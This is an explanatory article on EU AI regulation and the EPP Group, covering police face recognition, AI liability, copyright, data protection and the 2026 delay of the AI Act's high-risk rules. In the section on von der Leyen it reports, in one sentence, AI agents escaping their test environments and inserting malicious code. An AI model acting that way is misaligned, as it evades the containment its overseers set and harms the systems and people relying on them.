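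The Act also requires police to register the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights, and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority before using it. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, within limits of time and place. Police can use live identification only in countries that have passed a law allowing it, so a government that wants a full ban can keep one.

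The final Act gives police more freedom to use face recognition on recorded footage than the EPP's compromise did. It classifies this use as high-risk instead of banning it, and it lets an administrative authority approve a search up to 48 hours after it begins. Police need no approval to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime.

The EPP Group does not deserve most of the credit for this, because the Council wanted exceptions and could have refused a law without them. The June vote may have helped the governments by showing that at least 235 MEPs would accept live use, but the governments had adopted their own position six months earlier.

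### Who pays when AI causes harm

The AI Act sets duties and fines but gives a person harmed by an AI system no general right to compensation. In October 2020, before the Act existed, the Parliament adopted Voss's report on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, and asked the Commission to propose a law.

Under existing rules, a victim could usually claim from a manufacturer whose product was defective or from a person who had been careless. Voss wanted to cover cases where, as he said in the EPP Group statement, "there is neither a defect nor a fault". If a self-driving delivery vehicle injured a pedestrian although its maker had met every standard and its operator had taken every precaution, the operator would have to pay under Voss's plan. This is because operators of high-risk AI would be strictly liable, meaning that no proof of fault would be needed. Operators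 of other AI systems could escape liability by showing that they had taken proper care.

Under Voss's report, operators would have to carry insurance and would be liable for up to €2 million for death or injury, and up to €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that caused an economic loss. A cap helps insurers set a price, but it shifts part of the cost of a large accident to the victims, whose compensation would be reduced if their claims together exceeded the limit.

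In September 2022 the Commission proposed something weaker, an AI liability directive that kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the harmful output. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years later.

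In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Voss, who was steering the proposal through the Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI), called this a strategic mistake and said it would leave legal uncertainty that benefited only the largest technology companies.

The decision came from a Commission led by Ursula von der Leyen, an EPP politician. Virkkunen, her digital chief, defended it by arguing that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, since each country writes a directive into its own law. That is a fair objection to the form of the proposal, but a regulation, which applies directly, would have met it. The EPP Group did not take up Voss's cause either. In its position paper on digital policy, *A Sovereign, Secure and Competitive Union*, the group asks for fewer overlaps and lower compliance costs,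 but not for the directive's return.

Defenders of the withdrawal could also point to the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective software, including AI. But the directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data. It does not cover, for example, the income a job applicant loses when a biased system rejects her. It also leaves the gap Voss described in 2020, because the victim still has to show a defect.

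### Copyright and generative AI

Voss had also been the Parliament's rapporteur on the 2019 Copyright Directive. The directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has opted out. AI developers rely on this exception when they train models on text, images and music from the web. Voss argues that legislators did not write the exception with generative AI in mind, and that it leaves authors unprotected against systems that compete with them.

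He set out what he wanted in a report for the legal affairs committee, which adopted it in January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. The plenary adopted it in March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Parliament wants developers to provide an itemised list of the protected works they have used, where the AI Act requires only a summary. If a developer fails to disclose this, a court should presume that it used the work in question unless the developer proves otherwise. Parliament also wants fair payment for rights holders and a central opt-out register at the EU's intellectual property office. These rules would apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it.

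An opt-out is of limited use to authors unless developers disclose which works they used. A photographer can put a notice on her website, but copies of her pictures appear on sites she does not control, and she cannot tell whether a developer copied them before she objected. The presumption would give developers a reason to keep proper records, since only they know what they used.

Organisations of authors, musicians and publishers supported the demand for disclosure and payment. Technology trade bodies object that the 2019 exception already permits training, and that listing individual works is impractical when a dataset contains billions of web pages. They also warn that stricter rules will drive development out of Europe.

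The objection about cost resembles the EPP's own argument for sparing small firms, since a general duty to pay might strengthen the large companies that Voss wants to restrain. But many publishers and studios are also small firms. The EPP Group's position paper calls for both strong enforcement of creators' rights and legal certainty for users, but it does not say how to divide the cost.

The resolution binds nobody, but it puts political pressure on the Commission to propose a change to copyright law.

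### Personal data

In the June 2023 debate, Voss said negotiators should use the trilogues to remove overlaps between the AI Act and other laws, to "avoid the same mistakes as with GDPR", according to Agence Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. Voss had negotiated it for the EPP and became one of its best-known critics in the Parliament.

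His main complaint is that the law puts much the same duties on a sports club or a bakery as on a company whose business depends on personal data. In 2025 he proposed three layers: a light version of the law for small organisations that handle little data, something like the present law for most others, and stricter duties for companies that depend on personal data. In its paper, the EPP Group takes up the light layer, asking the Commission to consider a "GDPR-light" for small and medium-sized firms, but does not mention a stricter layer for the largest.

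A company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do with data. Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, was a small firm. Privacy groups have cited such cases to argue against exemptions based on staff numbers. Rules tiered by the amount and sensitivity of the data a company holds would largely answer this objection, but companies would then have to assess their own risk, as they do under the AI Act's filter for high-risk systems.

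Lighter paperwork alone would not make training AI much easier. A small company that wants to train a chatbot on ten years of customer emails needs a legal basis, such as the customers' consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs their interests. It must also show that the new use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the emails, and use no more data than necessary. Voss has argued for years that these principles fit badly with machine learning, in which developers often find a use for data only after it has been collected. In its paper, the group also asks to adjust the legal grounds for processing data to the needs of European businesses.

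The Commission moved in this direction on 19 November 2025, when it proposed a law amending the GDPR and other data rules alongside the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal states that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI systems, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right for people to object. It would permit some sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in a training set despite efforts to remove it. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would fall outside the law for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person concerned. The proposal does not include Voss's three layers.

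The Austrian privacy organisation noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, objected that the new definition would let companies escape the law by replacing names with codes. It also argued that a right to object is of little use to people who do not know that a developer has their data. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the change to the definition, though they supported some other simplifications. The Parliament and the Council adopted the AI law in June 2026 without the data proposal, which was proceeding separately and more slowly.

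## The 2026 delay of the high-risk rules and the arguments over it

A week before the Parliament's final vote on the AI Act in March 2024, the EPP's negotiator published a list of fixes the law would need, *Ten steps to make the AI Act an EU success story* (Voss, 2024). Voss called the law complicated and warned that it could widen the gap between Europe and other regions. According to Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024), many in the EPP disliked the compromise, and he drew up the list to make it easier for them to approve the Act. So at least some of the 153 EPP members who voted yes probably expected the Commission to soften the law's effects afterwards.

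Voss's first step concerned harmonised standards, which are written by two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and robustness, and a standard specifies what to measure and how to record it. The law presumes that a firm following a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Voss wanted standards to be the main way for small firms to comply, because this would cut their costs, and he asked the Commission to press for faster work on them.

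He also wanted official guidelines at least six months before the rules they explained took effect, an analysis of overlaps with other laws, and a tool for companies to check their own compliance without paying outside auditors. His tenth step was to suspend all fines until the other nine were complete. Companies would still have had legal duties but faced no fines for breaching them, whereas the 2026 law postponed the duties themselves.

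### Calls for a pause in 2025

The standards were due by August 2025, a year before the rules for listed high-risk uses were to take effect. CEN and CENELEC then postponed adopting them to 2026, as Adam Leon Smith reported in his newsletter.

In June 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the Act to take effect without common standards. Kristersson leads the Moderate Party, which belongs to the EPP. Kokalari, who voted against the Act in committee in 2023, is from the same party.

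Poland had proposed a "stop-the-clock" mechanism earlier that month. *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes it as a way to delay rules wherever the technical standards were missing. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, comes from an EPP party, but the official who promoted the plan to other governments, Dariusz Standerski, was a secretary of state in a digital ministry run by Tusk's left-wing coalition partner.

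German Chancellor Friedrich Merz leads the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), also an EPP party. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in June 2025 that he was "very open" to longer deadlines, Table.Media reported. By November, Germany and France both supported a 12-month delay of the high-risk rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*). Wildberger wanted companies to build products first and then examine their safety, instead of ruling out every risk beforehand. In April 2026, Merz went further and said he would push to exempt industrial AI from the current rules where possible, according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2026).

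Pressure also came from outside the EPP. IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reports that a Czech deputy minister suggested postponing everything not yet in force by two years, while Spain's digital minister supported simplification but did not want it to become deregulation. The technology lobby CCIA called for a pause in June 2025. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause to assess the Act's drawbacks.

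Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, was slower to move towards a delay. She warned ministers in June 2025 that merely discussing a postponement would make companies less willing to apply the rules, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. But she added that "we should not rule out postponing parts" of the Act if standards were late. The Commission proposed such a postponement five months later.

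### Von der Leyen's warnings and investment plans

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, a CDU politician, has promoted AI investment and warned about AI's risks. In May 2025 she said that AI would approach human reasoning "next year" rather than around 2050, and used this to argue for a more flexible EU budget. More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the remark and accused her of repeating company hype, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. By then her Commission had launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, and in September 2025 she promised heavy investment in "gigafactories", large computing centres where European start-ups could train models.

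A year later, von der Leyen told the Parliament that Europe could benefit most from AI without developing the most advanced models itself. She also called for Europe to "pace the frontier", citing AI agents that had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code, and announced plans to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes two critics. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after her Commission had worked with industry to deregulate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but criticised the lack of clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems.

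Vranken's charge fits the high-risk rules better than the rules for frontier models. The 2026 law delayed duties for systems used in hiring, schools or policing. It did not delay the duties to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, the ones she was warning about, and to reduce their risks. Virkkunen also warned in August 2026 that humans could lose control of AI, according to The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). The two politicians can fear frontier models and want lighter rules for a CV-sorting tool without contradicting themselves, though the distinction may matter little to people the tool rejects.

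### The group's October 2025 paper

On 7 October 2025, six weeks before the Commission's proposal, the EPP Group called in its digital policy paper for the "rapid adoption of a comprehensive digital omnibus package", an omnibus being a single law that amends several others. The group wanted to extend the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and to offset every new euro of regulatory cost with two euros of savings elsewhere in the same policy area. It also asked the Commission for a clear timetable for the AI Act's standards and guidelines.

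In the same paper the group asked the Commission to at least double the staff and funding of the units that implement EU digital law and to guarantee their operational independence. This is consistent with asking for fewer rules, since a government can have fewer rules and enforce them better. But extra staff in Brussels would do little for most of the high-risk rules, because national authorities enforce them. The extra staff would mainly help supervise large platforms and general-purpose models, whose providers are mostly American.

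### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which tied the start of the high-risk rules to whether standards and other support were ready. Once the Commission confirmed they were, companies would have six months to comply for listed uses and twelve months for AI in products. If it never confirmed this, the rules would start anyway on a final date.

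Kokalari led the Parliament's work for IMCO, together with Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, for LIBE. Voss was the EPP's shadow rapporteur in LIBE. The Parliament replaced the trigger with fixed dates, and the Council wanted the same timetable:

| Duty | Act of 2024 | Commission, 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk rules, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | When support is ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
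| High-risk rules, AI in products | 2 August 2027 | When support is ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

If the Commission had confirmed in October 2026 that the standards were ready, its own proposal would have required the makers of hiring software to comply from April 2027. The fixed date gives them until December 2027 regardless. Companies can plan around it, but the Parliament achieved this certainty by making the longest delay in the Commission's proposal automatic. For listed uses, the delay is 16 months, four more than France and Germany had backed.

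The law also extends some of the relief for small companies to "small mid-caps", broadly firms with fewer than 750 employees, as the EPP Group had asked. It narrows the definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer falls under the high-risk rules automatically, provided its failure would not endanger anyone. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift would probably no longer be covered automatically, but software that detects a person between closing doors still would be. Kokalari had argued that companies were leaving useful features out of safe products for fear of having them classed as high-risk.

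The EPP got less than it wanted on products more generally. The Parliament's March position would have allowed lighter AI Act duties for goods that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reports that the governments rejected any weakening for industrial AI in April, days after Merz had promised it. The deal of 7 May makes an exception only for machinery. AI in machines has to comply only with the machinery rules, which must offer an equivalent level of health and safety. Voss responded by asking legislators not to add AI requirements to the laws for particular sectors either. If they agreed, an AI feature in a machine could end up with no rules specific to AI, so the promise of equivalent protection depends on what the machinery rules come to require.

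National regulatory sandboxes, which were supposed to help small firms prepare, may now open a year later, in August 2027. However, the Commission's AI Office may set up an EU-wide sandbox, which is close to what Maydell proposed in 2022. The AI Office also becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It can carry out inspections, and the Commission must give it adequate resources, though the law does not require the doubling the EPP Group had requested.

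One change, a ban on "nudifier" tools, made the Act stricter. The Parliament and the Council both added it after users of the chatbot Grok created sexual images of real people. The ban covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026) supported the ban but asked legislators not to restrict photo editing, health care or fashion. The final text meets this request by allowing image generators with adequate technical safeguards against abuse.

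### The votes

IMCO and LIBE adopted the Parliament's position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The plenary followed on 26 March by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. On 16 June it approved the deal with the governments by a much smaller margin, 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the June result by group:

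| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 | 8 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 | 6 |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 | 5 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 | 2 |

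Most of the lost support was on the right. The EPP did not need it, because the 338 votes for the law from the EPP, S&D and Renew would have outnumbered the rest even if everyone else had voted no. Most Greens voted in favour, although they opposed reopening the Act. They welcomed the nudifier ban, and by mid-June a rejection would have let the original high-risk rules start within seven weeks.

### Whether firms could comply without standards

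The EPP's main argument was that companies could not reasonably follow rules whose technical details were missing. The delay in the standards supports this argument. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline, and the Parliament's committees noted in March 2026 that key standards might not be ready by August. The original timetable would have given companies a year between the standards appearing and the duties applying. If the standards appear at the end of 2026, the new date gives makers of listed high-risk systems about eleven months, so the postponement roughly restores the original interval.

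Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a company can show in another way that its system is accurate and its records complete, so "cannot comply" is too strong. The alternative costs more, however, and leaves the company less sure of the result. The lack of standards matters most for biometric systems, whose makers must pay an outside body to assess them if there is no harmonised standard to follow. Voss's 2024 proposal to suspend fines would have addressed much of this difficulty while keeping the duties in place. Companies would still have had to assess their risks and keep logs as well as they could, but they would not have been fined for guessing a technical detail wrong.

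### Who loses from the delay

Critics on the left and in civil society pointed to the people these systems affect. A job applicant rejected by hiring software in early 2027 can still use data protection and discrimination law, but the software's maker does not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements to test it and design it for human oversight. Part of this loss of protection is permanent, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless public authorities use them or the maker later changes the design significantly. Each month of delay therefore lets companies sell more systems that may never have to meet the requirements.

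According to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Greens and The Left said in the June debate that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Some MEPs had already told Euronews in November 2025 that large technology companies were stalling on compliance while spending more than ever on lobbying. CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays* reports that Virkkunen held 29 meetings with companies in her first 100 days, many of them about AI. These meetings don't prove that lobbying caused the delay, particularly since the standards were late and governments with different politics wanted more time.

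The worry that a delay rewards companies for waiting is harder to dismiss, and Virkkunen had voiced a version of it herself. A company that prepared for August 2026 spent money that a competitor saved by waiting. If the standards slip again, companies that wait can expect another delay on the same grounds. Under the Commission's trigger, slow work on the standards would have postponed the duties automatically, and industry takes part in that work. The Parliament's fixed dates reduce this problem.

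### Whether the EU cut too little

Groups to the EPP's right wanted deeper cuts. Piotr Müller, who negotiated for the ECR, supported the committee text in March as a partial step. In the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, he asked the Parliament to remove duties that companies could not carry out in practice and allow more room for research and business use. He also regretted that the committees had rejected an amendment that would have required the Commission to record its exchanges with major AI providers. In June the ECR mostly abstained because the final text did not go far enough. Renew made a similar complaint in the debate but mostly voted in favour.

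Müller was right that the law mainly changes dates. From December 2027 the maker of a hiring tool will face nearly the same requirements as it would have in 2026. The EPP and the three groups to its right held 377 of the 718 occupied seats in June, so in theory they could have passed a more radical text. But the governments had just refused a broader exemption for industrial AI, and with the August deadline approaching, such a text would probably have failed in the trilogues.

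The benefit of deeper cuts depends partly on the cost of compliance. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated this cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. Start-ups, unlike most large manufacturers, often don't already have such a system. These figures support the EPP's case for relief based on size better than the right's case for removing duties for everyone. They are forecasts, because nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules.

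Simplification also costs companies money, because those that have to follow several rounds of changes pay advisers for each one. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports on Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the EU's simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated. Their complaints were about a dozen or so omnibus laws in many sectors, so they don't measure the effect of the AI law.

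Data on AI adoption do not settle the dispute either. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 13.5 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025. So the Act's entry into force did not stop adoption from growing quickly. But the high-risk duties had not begun, and most business uses of AI, such as drafting text, would not fall under them. A better test would compare AI adoption for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, before and after December 2027.

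### The group's demands since August 2026

Since the law's adoption, the EPP Group has paid more attention to Europe's capacity to build AI. In autumn 2026 it organised a hearing with EU institutions and industry on semiconductors and the Cloud and AI Development Act, according to the EPP Group's *Securing Europe's Digital and Industrial Future*. The Commission proposed that act to increase demand for European cloud services and triple the EU's computing capacity. The group presents the subject as a matter of technological sovereignty and competitiveness, much as it did in its 2025 paper.

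The EPP Group has also continued Voss's campaign for creators. In *Europe must put human creativity at the heart of its AI ambitions*, it says it wants Europe to use AI's potential while protecting cultural diversity and ensuring that artists can still make a living from their work.
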